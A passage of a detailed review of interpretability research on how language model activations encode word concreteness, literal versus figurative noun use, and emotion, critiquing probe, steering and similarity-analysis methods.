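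In work on static vectors, too, disagreement between raters explains little of the prediction error. Charbonnier and Wartena expected their model to make its largest errors on words that raters disagreed about, but the correlation between the variance of a word's ratings and the prediction error was only 0.132, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the errors. *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors* reports that leaving out unreliable ratings improved the results only when the test data were cleaned as well. However, Ciria, Arias-Trejo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conceptual Concreteness from Sensorimotor Information Using Artificial Neural Networks*, predicted concreteness from ratings of sensory and motor experience, and their analysis of the errors suggests that variation between raters is informative.

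A third possibility is that abstract words depend more on context. Audet and Burgess, in *Using a High-dimensional Memory Model*, discuss the context-availability model of 1983, a psychological theory that people find abstract words harder to understand because a suitable context comes to mind less readily. Armeni and colleagues note that in ordinary text, concrete words occur in a narrower range of contexts than abstract ones. An activation for *respite* or *notion*, recorded in a single fixed prompt, may therefore leave more of the word's meaning unspecified than an activation for *eyebrow* does.

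*Does Vision Pre-Training Impact How Models Handle Concreteness?* (2026) applies the same idea to attention. For each layer, it correlates a word's concreteness with its attention entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. The entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token and highest if the attention is spread evenly. But the spread of attention doesn't show how much a word depends on context, because a word can depend heavily on a single neighbour, as *chain* does in *chain of events*. A more direct test would repeat the three finer comparisons with words in isolation and in many sentences. If context is the reason, sentences should help most for the most abstract words.

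Even then, context would explain only why the abstract end is hard. The advantage of the mid-range boundary probably has to do with the two peaks in the ratings. If the activations reflect two kinds of word more than a smooth scale, they will change most steeply somewhere between the peaks, so words on either side of that point will be easy to separate, while words within one kind will be hard to put in order. Knupleš and colleagues' classifier, which used no activations, also had more trouble separating mid-scale nouns from the most abstract ones than from the most concrete ones. So at least part of the order of difficulty may come from English vocabulary itself, in which case any good representation of that vocabulary would show it too.

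Part of speech could contribute to a probe's accuracy in datasets that mix nouns with other words. Nouns have higher average concreteness ratings than adjectives, so a boundary near 3 partly separates the two, a distinction that probes learn easily. Boundaries near 2 or 4 separate them less well.

### Separation without two clusters

In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) looked for separate clusters of concrete and abstract nouns but didn't find them. They trained many small transformer decoders, each with six layers and about 64 million parameters, to write English captions for videos. Some models received the video as input, while others received a Chinese caption or another English one. The researchers then compared the models' vectors for the 1,000 most concrete and the 1,000 most abstract words in the norms.

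One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a word's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In models trained only on English captions, concrete and abstract nouns hardly separated by this measure, with an average score of 0.021 for the starting vectors and 0.054 after the last layer.

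The results were different with a clustering program that did not need the number of clusters fixed in advance. After the last layer, 89% of the words were in a cluster where their own category was in the majority, up from 75% for the starting vectors. But the clusters were small, and on average the largest group of concrete or abstract words within a single cluster contained only about 50 of the category's 1,000. Concrete words thus tend to be near other concrete words, but they don't form a single region. Mickus and colleagues infer that concreteness is not the main factor organising these vectors.

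This is consistent with the success of linear probes. Suppose one number in each activation is 0 for every abstract noun and 2 for every concrete noun, while 100 other numbers vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to concreteness. Two nouns from the same category are then about √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and two from different categories about √204 ≈ 14.3. The silhouette score is only about 0.01 because the distances depend mostly on the other 100 numbers, but a probe that uses only the first number separates the categories perfectly.

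The same experiment compared models that had video input with models that had only text. For the starting vectors, the silhouette score was slightly higher in the video models (0.026 against 0.021), but after the last layer it was slightly lower (0.049 against 0.054). *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compares Llama language models with versions also trained on images, on a larger scale. Given the same text-only prompts, the versions with image training organise words more clearly by concreteness, and their concreteness ratings are closer to people's. Training on images therefore seems to sharpen the distinction, although static vectors show that text alone is enough to learn it.

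A direction that separates the two categories may encode more than concreteness. *multiple independent semantic axes in gemma 3 270m*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions signs of an axis in GPT-2 that runs from abstract and social to concrete and physical, then uses sparse features to investigate what such an axis consists of. If the abstract nouns in a test are mostly social ones, such as *justice*, a probe could be detecting social content.

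### Do people and models group nouns alike?

Representational similarity analysis compares people and models without looking for any particular property. It compares which items are close together in each system. For n nouns, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers measure the similarity of every pair in each system and correlate the two lists, so it doesn't matter that one system has 1,024 numbers per word and the other consists of human choices. For a language model, the similarity is often the cosine of the angle between two activations:

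cos(h₁, h₂) = h₁·h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

An odd-one-out task can measure how similar people judge words to be. Someone who picks *justice* as the odd one out among *table*, *dog* and *justice* has implicitly judged *table* and *dog* to be the most similar pair. Over many trials, a pair's similarity is the share in which people left the two words together.

With four nouns there are six pairs. These numbers are invented:

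| Pair | Similarity for people | Similarity in a model |
|---|---|---|
| *table*, *dog* | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| *justice*, *theory* | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| *table*, *theory* | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| *dog*, *justice* | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| *table*, *justice* | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| *dog*, *theory* | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.43, and all of this agreement comes from concreteness. In both columns, the two pairs whose words belong to the same category have the highest values. But the columns rank those two pairs in opposite order, and the rank correlation among the four mixed pairs is −0.8. Researchers therefore need to know how much of an overall correlation remains without concreteness to interpret it. They can remove concreteness by taking its direction u, scaled to length 1, and replacing each activation h with h − (h·u)u, which leaves no difference between words along u.

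Researchers used an odd-one-out task with 40 people to measure how similar they found the words in a set of abstract and concrete nouns. They compared the results with similarities in five models: two kinds of static vectors (word2vec and fastText), two sizes of BERT, and GPT-2. The human similarities were significantly aligned with those in the models, and both were aligned with concreteness ratings from the same participants. Removing concreteness from the models' representations substantially reduced their alignment with the human similarities, but removing other word characteristics that psychologists commonly study did not. The alignment thus seems to depend on concreteness and not much on the other characteristics.

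The choice of nouns makes this result less surprising. In a set of 20 concrete and 20 abstract nouns, for example, 400 of the 780 pairs are mixed. The largest difference among the pairs is then likely to be whether they are mixed, and the similarities from any two systems that reflect this difference will correlate. A set of only concrete nouns, such as tools, animals and foods, would vary little in concreteness and might reveal agreement on other properties. The models are also old and small by current standards. Still, the experiment adds evidence that probes can't provide, because concreteness shaped the similarities in both people and models without anyone asking the participants to think about it or training a probe to look for it.

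### Effects on what models do

Concreteness also affects how easily a language model learns to repeat a noun from earlier in a text. In 2024, Armeni and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a set of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved many intermediate versions during training. In each test, a character reads a list of three nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the same list again. The researchers measured the model's loss on each noun, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave it, and compared the two readings:

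change in loss = 1 − (loss on the second reading / loss on the first reading)

If a noun's probability rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, its loss falls from 10 bits to 1 bit, a 90% reduction. A model that has learned to retrieve nouns from the list reduces the loss by close to 100%.

All the models began to acquire this ability after one to two billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the total. At that point, the change in loss was 7 to 17 percentage points greater for the 500 most concrete nouns than for the 500 most abstract ones, with the largest differences in the smallest models. By the end of training, only the three smallest models, with up to 70 million parameters, still retrieved concrete nouns better, by 2 to 6 points. Armeni and colleagues speculate that models early in training benefit from the narrower, more predictable contexts of concrete nouns, and that this matters less as training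 goes on.

The result could also reflect word frequency, because the measure is the percentage change in loss. Suppose a concrete noun has a loss of 15 on the first reading because it is rare, an abstract noun has a loss of 10, and both have a loss of 3 on the second reading. The loss falls by 80% for the concrete noun and 70% for the abstract one, even though the model predicts both equally well the second time. Armeni and colleagues left the influence of word frequency to future work, and they used only one story. They measured the models' predictions, so their result doesn't show what the activations contain.

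Yao, Duan and colleagues connect the two by intervening inside a model. In *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?* (2026), a conference abstract, they identified the units in the feed-forward parts of two models that contributed most to predicting concreteness, and set them to zero. They then checked how well the models' concreteness ratings still matched people's, compared with switching off random units:

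| Model | Intact | Concreteness units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.472 | 0.189 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.695 |

This is good evidence that Gemma uses these units when it rates words, because the correlation fell by 0.283, compared with 0.049 with random units. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the drop with random units was more than half as large.

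Yao and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict brain scans of people processing language. In the angular gyrus, a brain region associated with concrete concepts, switching off the concreteness units lowered the prediction score by 0.042 for Gemma and 0.010 for Qwen. Switching off random units raised it by 0.004 for Gemma and 0.032 for Qwen. Qwen's score moved three times as far with random units as with the concreteness units, which suggests that its result is within the noise and that the evidence for a link between these units and the brain comes mainly from Gemma.

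## Literal and figurative uses of the same noun

*Window* has a single concreteness rating, but people use the word for both panes of glass and brief opportunities. A probe trained and tested on such ratings does not have to distinguish these uses. Ghosh and Jiang therefore compared sentences that use the same noun literally ("The window on the second floor was broken") and figuratively (*a window of opportunity*). If activations contained only a fixed property of the word, such as its concreteness rating, a probe would give both sentences the same score.

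### Five hundred pairs

The researchers tested four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS-20B. To train the probes, they collected 50,000 Wikipedia sentences containing rated nouns, with each noun used at most 20 times, then reduced the set to 25,000 sentences while keeping a wide spread of ratings.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote one literal and one figurative test sentence for each of 600 nouns rated above 4.5. For example, a storm damages a roof in one sentence, and a policy puts a roof on salaries in the other. Two annotators accepted all the literal sentences and 572 of the figurative ones, and Ghosh and Jiang drew 500 pairs from these.

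Ghosh and Jiang left out 14 sentences in which the noun had a different established sense rather than a figurative one, as *root* does in *square root*. This makes the test cleaner but less informative. A square root is less concrete than a tree root, but the phrase isn't figurative, so such pairs could have shown whether a probe detects concreteness or figurativeness. In the remaining pairs, concreteness and figurativeness always change together. They acknowledge this, and add that figurative language can't be reduced to differences in concreteness.

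### Predictions that diverge from layer 2

Each sentence comes with the question about the noun's concreteness, and a nonlinear probe predicts a rating from the activation of the prompt's last token. For each layer ℓ, Ghosh and Jiang then compute how far the prediction is from the published rating:

δ(ℓ) = predicted rating(ℓ) − published rating

Suppose a noun is rated 4.8. If the probe predicts 4.9 for the literal sentence, δ is 0.1, and if it predicts 3.9 for the figurative one, δ is −0.9. In Llama, the average δ is positive for literal uses and negative for figurative ones from about layer 2, and the two averages continue to differ up to the final layer. The other three models show the same pattern.

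The probe's training labels did not distinguish literal from figurative uses. *Chain* had the same label in a Wikipedia sentence about a bicycle as in one about a chain of events. A probe that had memorized every noun's rating would therefore make the same prediction for both sentences in a test pair, and the averages would not differ.

Memorization is a bigger problem for the correlation of 0.98 obtained without a sentence. Ghosh and Jiang describe an 80–20 split in the main text and ten-fold cross-validation in an appendix, but don't mention splitting by noun. With 15,853 different nouns and at most 20 sentences for each, between 39% and 73% of the sentences must share their noun with another. In random ten-fold cross-validation, roughly 39% to 66% of the test items would then have a noun that is also in the training data.

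If the probe predicted the repeated nouns perfectly and the other nouns only as well as Charbonnier and Wartena's static vectors did (a correlation of 0.905), the overall correlation would be roughly between 0.94 and 0.97. Repeated nouns could therefore account for at least half of the apparent improvement over static vectors, though probably not all of it.

### The noun or its neighbours

The divergence in the test pairs has another possible explanation, which Ghosh and Jiang don't discuss. Figurative sentences tend to contain other abstract words. For example, the literal *roof* appears with *storm*, and the figurative one with *policy* and *salaries*. Concrete nouns in Wikipedia probably also tend to occur near other concrete words, so a probe trained on those sentences could learn to lower its prediction when the neighbouring words are abstract. The predictions would then diverge even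 if the model's activations did not encode the meaning of *roof* in either sentence.

The early layers make this more plausible. In the first layer, attention can only bring the starting vectors of other tokens to the last token, which amounts to an unordered collection of words. In the second layer, it can bring activations that already include some context, such as an activation at *roof* that contains information from *policy*. The last token could therefore hold information about the neighbouring words from layer 1, but information about the noun's meaning in context only from about layer 2.

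A sentence such as "The committee debated the theory of justice beside an open window" would help to separate the two explanations. The window is literal but the words around it are mostly abstract, so a probe that tracks the noun's own meaning should still predict a high concreteness rating. A simpler check would be to measure how well the average concreteness of the other words distinguishes the literal sentences from the figurative ones.

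The models may also have computed the noun's concreteness only because they were prompted to rate it, so experiments without a rating question are valuable.

### Early changes without a rating question

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 245 idioms that also make sense literally. They gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and looked at the model's predictions for the next word. Words like *old* or *sick* fit the figurative meaning, and words like *angry* fit the literal one.

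Oh and colleagues then replaced what a layer adds at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. If the layer helps to retrieve the figurative meaning, this should make the figurative continuations less likely. Doing this to the attention part of layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 3, and similar experiments on three other models also pointed to early layers.

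In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B's activations at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6. When he replaced a word of the idiom with a near-synonym, as in *a slice of cake*, the similarity stayed below about 0.45, although the literal meaning had barely changed. Nearby abstract words can't easily explain this difference, because the rest of the sentence was the same.

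Idioms may be a special case, since a model can store the meaning of a familiar phrase as it does a word's. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) looks at metaphors more generally. It uses 25 pairs of sentences, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes", and examines the activations at the shared word in five models. Since these models are decoders, the activation at *crushed* can reflect *news*, which comes before it, but not *hopes*, which comes after.

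They followed each activation through the layers along one direction and measured how its movement was distributed over different scales, from changes between neighbouring layers to slow drifts across the whole model. The measure has the same form as attention entropy but uses the share of movement at each scale, so it is high when the movement is spread evenly over the scales. They calculated it at each layer. In every model, metaphorical uses had higher entropy than literal uses over a continuous range of layers. This range was 16% to 34% of the model's depth in LLaMA-2 7B and 21% to 54% in GPT-2 Medium.

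The effect is small. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropies lie between 2.2 and 3.1, and literal and metaphorical uses differ only in the second decimal place. The effect also doesn't show what the activations contain. But pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity did not produce the effect, so it is less likely to arise just because metaphorical sentences are harder.

Together, these experiments make it likely that models begin to distinguish literal from figurative uses early, whether or not they are prompted about concreteness. The results support the timing that Ghosh and Jiang report more strongly than they support the concreteness interpretation, because none of the experiments measured concreteness.

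### A weaker result for verbs

Ghosh and Jiang repeated the comparison with verbs, using pairs like "He grasped the ball" and "He grasped the opportunity". The Llama probe again predicted higher concreteness for the literal uses at every layer, but the gap was smaller than for nouns and narrowed after the early layers. They argue that figurative use changes a verb's concreteness less than a noun's. Grasping an opportunity is clearly figurative, but it is harder to say how much less concrete it is than grasping a ball.

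The spread of the ratings may also contribute. In the paper's data, verb ratings have a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 1.01 for nouns, so a probe trained on verbs learns to predict within a narrower range, and the same change in context may produce a smaller difference. Dividing δ by the spread of the predictions would make the verb and noun results easier to compare.

### One direction for all layers

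Ghosh and Jiang tested whether a linear rule can also separate the two uses. They computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer from 2,256 Wikipedia sentences with nouns rated at least 4 and 2,116 with nouns rated at most 2, then looked for a single direction that would work for all layers.

To find it, they stacked the differences of means into a matrix W with one row per layer and applied singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

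W = UΣVᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other and ordered by importance. The most important one is the direction v that maximises

Σ (w(ℓ)·v)²

where w(ℓ) is the difference of means at layer ℓ and the sum runs over all layers. It is the direction that captures as much as possible of all the differences together. (The opposite direction, −v, does so equally well, so researchers have to choose which end counts as concrete.)

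Ghosh and Jiang projected the activations for the 1,000 test sentences onto v. From the middle layers to the last, the AUROC was about 0.90, so the literal use scored higher than the figurative one in about nine out of ten comparisons. This is arguably their strongest result, because they had built the direction from other sentences, using only fixed ratings, and it still separated two uses of the same nouns. Abstract neighbours may still have contributed to the difference, since they would also affect the projection.

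Ghosh and Jiang conclude from the rise in AUROC with depth that models compress concreteness into one direction in their later layers. But the stacking might produce this pattern by itself, because the sum above uses squared lengths, which gives layers with larger differences of means more influence on v.

Suppose a model had three layers and two numbers per activation, with differences of means of (1,0), (1,0) and (0,3). The direction (1,0) gives a sum of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and (0,1) gives 0 + 0 + 9 = 9. The decomposition therefore returns (0,1), even though the categories differ along it in only one of the three layers. If every difference were first scaled to length 1, the sums would be 2 and 1, and the decomposition would return (1,0).

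In real models, activations get longer across the layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) says that activations commonly grow by several orders of magnitude between the starting vectors and the final layers. The differences of means probably grow too, though not necessarily at the same rate. If so, v mostly reflects the later layers, which would explain why it works best there.

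Scaling the differences would not remove all of the late layers' advantage. Csordás and colleagues also found that most layers in the second half of the model change the residual stream relatively little. The differences of means from these layers are therefore likely to resemble each other, so the direction they share is counted many times.

Computing the AUROC of each layer's own difference of means on the same test pairs would settle much of this. If that AUROC were already high in the early layers, concreteness would be linearly recoverable there too, but along a different direction, and the rise with depth would reflect how similar each layer is to the late ones.

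### Is one direction enough?

Ghosh and Jiang also tried using the two, three or four most important directions from the decomposition. The AUROC in the middle and later layers fell with each added direction, and they take this as further evidence that models encode concreteness along one direction.

But they averaged the scores on the different directions, and an average of projections is itself a projection onto one direction. For two directions v₁ and v₂,

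½(h·v₁ + h·v₂) = h·½(v₁ + v₂)

The comparison shows that v₁ works better than the midpoint between v₁ and v₂, but it doesn't test how well a probe would work if it could weight v₁ and v₂ separately.

Averaging in the score from a second direction can make literal and figurative uses much harder to separate, even when that direction contains useful information. Suppose literal uses score 1.8 higher than figurative ones on v₁, and the scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.90. Suppose literal uses also score 0.9 *lower* on v₂, with the same spread and independently of v₁. Averaging the two scores partly cancels the difference between the groups and reduces the AUROC to 0.67. A probe that subtracts a suitable multiple of the second score from the first would reach 0.92.

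A better test would remove v from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. If that probe still separated literal from figurative uses on new nouns, v would not contain all the information that distinguishes the two uses. The main result would still hold, since it requires only that one direction be enough for an AUROC of about 0.90.

Work on metaphor is similarly inconclusive about the number of directions. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked seven models whether short sentences were literal or metaphorical, then tried to correct wrong answers by changing the activation at the full stop. They compared adding the difference of means with replacing the activation's components along 16 or 32 trained directions. Replacing the components corrected more answers in four models (71% against 54% in Llama-3.1-8B), but fewer in the other three (45% against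 64% in Mistral 7B).

### Recognising idioms, metaphors and metonymy

Ghosh and Jiang next used their direction to detect figurative nouns in existing datasets. These cover idioms, metaphors and metonymy, in which a word stands for something associated with it, as when *the city* means the people who live there. In Llama, they projected the noun's activation at layer 20 onto v, without training on the datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on each dataset, using all 4,096 numbers of the last layer's activation.

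| Dataset | Type | One direction, Llama | Trained classifier, Llama | One direction, other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGPIE | Idioms | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.936–0.974 |
| EPIE | Idioms | 0.953 | 0.992 | 0.917–0.976 |
| VUA | Metaphor | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.931–0.967 |
| MUNCH | Metaphor | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.920–0.965 |
| ConMeC | Metonymy | 0.602 | 0.626 | 0.554–0.612 |
| MetFuse | Metonymy | 0.857 | 0.963 | 0.853–0.862 |

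The figures are AUROCs, for which chance level is 0.5. Ghosh and Jiang state that the single direction recovers more than 95% of the trained classifier's performance on every dataset, but on MetFuse it recovers 89%. Dividing one AUROC by another is also misleading, because random guessing would then recover 80% of the trained classifier's performance on ConMeC. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC before dividing gives 93% for MAGPIE, 81% for ConMeC and 77% for MetFuse.

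This test also bears on the problem of the rating question, because it uses the activation at the noun. In a decoder, a question can't affect the activation at a noun that comes before it. So if Ghosh and Jiang read the noun in the sentence, and not where the question repeats it, the direction works on activations that the question about concreteness didn't influence.

The high scores for idioms and metaphors may depend partly on which nouns are in the data. Ghosh and Jiang took 1,000 figurative and 1,000 literal examples from each of these four datasets, but don't describe matching the nouns between the two groups. If the figurative examples contain more nouns like *point* and *level*, and the literal ones more nouns like *kitchen*, a concreteness direction can separate them without reflecting how each noun is used in context. The published concreteness ratings alone might separate them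 well, and would be a useful baseline.

Chakrabarti and colleagues did match the words, and their results were very different. They took 200 natural pairs from the same metaphor corpus, VUA, each with a literal and a metaphorical use of one word. They computed a direction from their 25 invented pairs by summing the differences between metaphorical and literal updates over all layers. This sum is practically the difference of means at the final layer, because the updates add up to the whole change from the starting vector to the final activation, and the two uses have nearly identical starting vectors. With this direction, the metaphorical use fell on the correct side in only 107 of the 200 natural pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

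The comparison with Ghosh and Jiang's 0.957 is unfair because Chakrabarti and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller and older model, with a direction based on few examples and with words other than nouns. Many of the corpus's metaphors are also so conventional that speakers hardly notice them. Still, the comparison shows that separating figurative from literal examples is much harder in some settings when both contain the same words.

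Metonymy could help to distinguish concreteness from figurativeness, because a metonymic noun is figurative but usually still refers to something concrete. Ghosh and Jiang explain the low scores this way. The explanation fits the direction's result on ConMeC, but the trained classifier, which could use any information in the final activation, did hardly better there (0.626), so the distinction seems difficult to recover in this dataset by any method they tried. On MetFuse, which concentrates on places and institutions, the trained classifier reached 0.963 and the direction 0.857. This gap is larger than the one on ConMeC, which suggests that the activations contain information about metonymy that isn't on the concreteness direction.

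### Steering the rewrites

To see whether the direction affects what models write, Ghosh and Jiang used steering. They gave each model a sentence with the instruction "Rewrite the following sentence clearly and naturally", and at one layer changed the activation h to

h + αu

where u is the concreteness direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength of the push. They used α = 40 to make rewrites more literal and α = −40 to make them more figurative. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the added vector stays in it, and all later layers compute their own contributions from the changed activation. The model's weights stay the same.

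For each model and direction of steering, two annotators judged 100 rewrites with steering and 100 without:

| Model | Layer | Literal sentences that became figurative | Figurative sentences that became literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 12 (unsteered: 0) | 71 (unsteered: 42) |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 10 (unsteered: 0) | 68 (unsteered: 45) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 9 (unsteered: 0) | 67 (unsteered: 52) |
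| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 15 (unsteered: 0) | 75 (unsteered: 39) |

All eight comparisons go in the intended direction, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If steering had no effect, it would be rare to get nine figurative rewrites out of 100 in one set and none in the other. The least certain result is Gemma's increase from 52 to 67, which is about twice its standard error if the two sets of rewrites are treated as independent samples.

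The rates can't show which model relies most on the direction, because a push of 40 is larger relative to some models' activations than others'. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the same added vector barely affects a long residual stream but can rotate a short one substantially. A push of 40 at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees if the activation has length 40, but by only about 6 degrees if it has length 400. Setting α to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at the chosen layer would make the models more comparable.

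Ghosh and Jiang also did not compare their steering direction with a random direction of the same length. Disturbing the activations might itself produce odd phrasing that annotators judge to be figurative, and Ghosh and Jiang note that stronger steering often led to noise. Oh and colleagues included a similar control in their work on idioms. When they copied the components that process idioms from an idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase, the probability of figurative continuations rose by 0.17 on average, compared with a change of −0.008 when they copied random components.

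### What steering changes

"Concreteness" may not be the right name for what changes in these examples. Steering Llama towards the concrete end turned a sentence about "the gatekeeper of her family's secrets" into one in which the secrets were her responsibility to keep. The new sentence is more literal, but it replaces a noun for a person with the abstract noun *responsibility*. Similarly, an apology that had "served as a bridge" became one that "provided a way" to heal a relationship.

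Pushing towards the abstract end did not remove concrete nouns. "She struggled to push the heavy door open" became "The heavy door battled her attempts to push it open." The concrete noun "door" remained, but the verb became figurative. A direction that controlled only the concreteness of nouns should have produced different changes. In these examples, the direction acts more like a control for how literally the whole sentence is phrased, which is also what the annotators judged. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may encode other properties that correlate with concreteness.

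Steering worked better towards literal rewrites than figurative ones, even after subtracting the unsteered results (15 to 36 more sentences out of 100 for literal rewrites, and 9 to 15 for figurative ones). Ghosh and Jiang suggest that figurative language is harder to produce because it must connect two different concepts and preserve the meaning. The instruction to write clearly probably also helps literal rewrites.

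Li and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They asked models to explain an adjective in sentences such as "The pavement was icy", and steered the models' activations with five times the difference between the mean activations for metaphorical and literal sentences. In all seven models, literal explanations became metaphorical more often (26–52% across models) than metaphorical explanations became literal (3–28%). In one case, Llama's explanation of *icy* changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly".

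The two results are compatible because "literal" means different things in the two tasks. In one task, a rewrite counts as literal if it expresses the same idea in plain words, which is easy for a sentence about a gatekeeper of secrets. In the other, a literal explanation of *warm* in "The welcome was warm" would have to be about temperature, which makes no sense for a welcome. The relative ease of steering in the two directions therefore depends on the task, and is little evidence of how activations encode the difference between literal and figurative uses.

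## Valence and emotion in activations

Valence is almost unrelated to concreteness across nouns, so researchers need separate experiments to study it. They also use the term for different things. Some studies measure the valence of single words, others the sentiment of a passage, and others the emotion of a character in the passage. In the sentence "This comedy about a grieving widow is a delight", the word *grieving* is unpleasant, the sentence is positive overall, and the widow is sad. An activation that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

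### Word valence in GPT-2

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, measured word valence in GPT-2, a decoder from 2019 with 12 layers. They did not train a probe. Instead, they compared the activation of each word with those of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words:

score(w) = [mean cos(w, pleasant) − mean cos(w, unpleasant)] / SD

Here SD is the standard deviation of all the cosines. If a word's average cosine is 0.55 with the pleasant words and 0.25 with the unpleasant ones, and the SD is 0.20, its score is 1.5. Wolfe and Caliskan then correlated the scores with three sets of human ratings, which covered 399, 1,034 and 13,915 words.

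They put the words into different contexts to see whether an activation reflects the word or its surroundings. One context was always "This is …", and another was a random Reddit comment. In the aligned context, a very pleasant word followed "It is very pleasant to think of", and in the misaligned context it followed the unpleasant version of that phrase.

In layer 8, the correlations for the random, "This is …" and misaligned contexts were within 0.01 of each other. In layer 11, the correlations ranged from 0.55 in the misaligned context to 0.77, with "This is …" at 0.76. A late activation can therefore mix the valence of a word with the sentiment of the text before it, so the activation of *funeral* after a pleasant phrase contains some of the phrase's pleasantness. A phrase that matched the word improved the correlation by at most 0.01 over "This is …".

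The correlation also depended on whether the tokenizer split a word. For single-token words, it was already 0.70 in layer 0, before the model used any context, while for words with several tokens it peaked at only 0.46, in layer 8.

In the top layer, the correlation for "This is …" fell to 0.32, but the activations still contained the information. A few numbers in these activations are so large that they dominate the cosine. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, though they share only the first number. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the directions along which the activations varied most, the correlation rose to 0.76. A linear probe would be less affected, because it can give the large numbers small weights.

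With two such directions removed, layer 8 reached 0.87 in the "This is …" context. An earlier version of the test reached 0.88 with static word vectors. As with concreteness, language model layers have no clear advantage over static vectors for ratings of isolated words.

### Building emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its chatbot models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the emotions of characters.

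They chose 171 emotion words, such as *happy* and *desperate*, and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. In every story a character feels the emotion. They recorded the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and averaged them. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = μ(e) − μ(all emotions)

This is a difference of means, but it compares one emotion with the average of all 171 instead of with an opposite. The stories for every emotion cover the same topics, so the vectors are unlikely to come from differences in topic.

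As a further control, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half the variation in its activations, and removed them from the emotion vectors. Their qualitative findings were the same without this step. They acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories. For instance, if the model tends to write about panic in short sentences, the panic vector may partly encode short sentences.

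To find out how the vectors are organised, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, across the 45 emotions that had such ratings. The second accounted for 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal ratings. Like most of their results, these come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

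The analysis found valence and arousal without using the ratings, but other components account for 59% of the variation among the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the result very surprising, and expect that simple word vectors might show a similar structure.

### What the emotion vectors respond to

The vectors come from stories about characters' feelings, but they don't simply track how the person in a text feels. In one test, a user tells the model "I feel really great right now" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The two messages produced no clear difference in early layers, but in later layers the activations moved further along the vector for *terrified* when the dose was 8,000 mg.

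Only one digit differs between the messages, so emotional vocabulary can't explain this. Most tests with sentence pairs, including the literal and figurative pairs for nouns, don't control the wording this tightly. The later layers must combine the number with the rest of the message, and they represent the danger of the situation, or perhaps the alarmed reply it calls for.

To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages that call for a different emotion in return, such as an excited announcement about putting all one's savings into a cryptocurrency. They projected the model's activations onto the emotion vectors at the end of each message and again just before the reply. The two sets of projections were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). Projections during the reply correlated more strongly with those just before it (r = 0.87) than with those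 at the end of the message (r = 0.59). The vectors seem to encode the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words.

The researchers also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. They wrote dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated, and trained a logistic probe to tell 15 emotions apart. On dialogues outside its training set, the probe got between 39% and 83% right, depending on the type of dialogue, against a chance level of about 7%. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of their dialogues, which testing on new items from the same generated dataset would not have revealed.

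### Steering choices between activities

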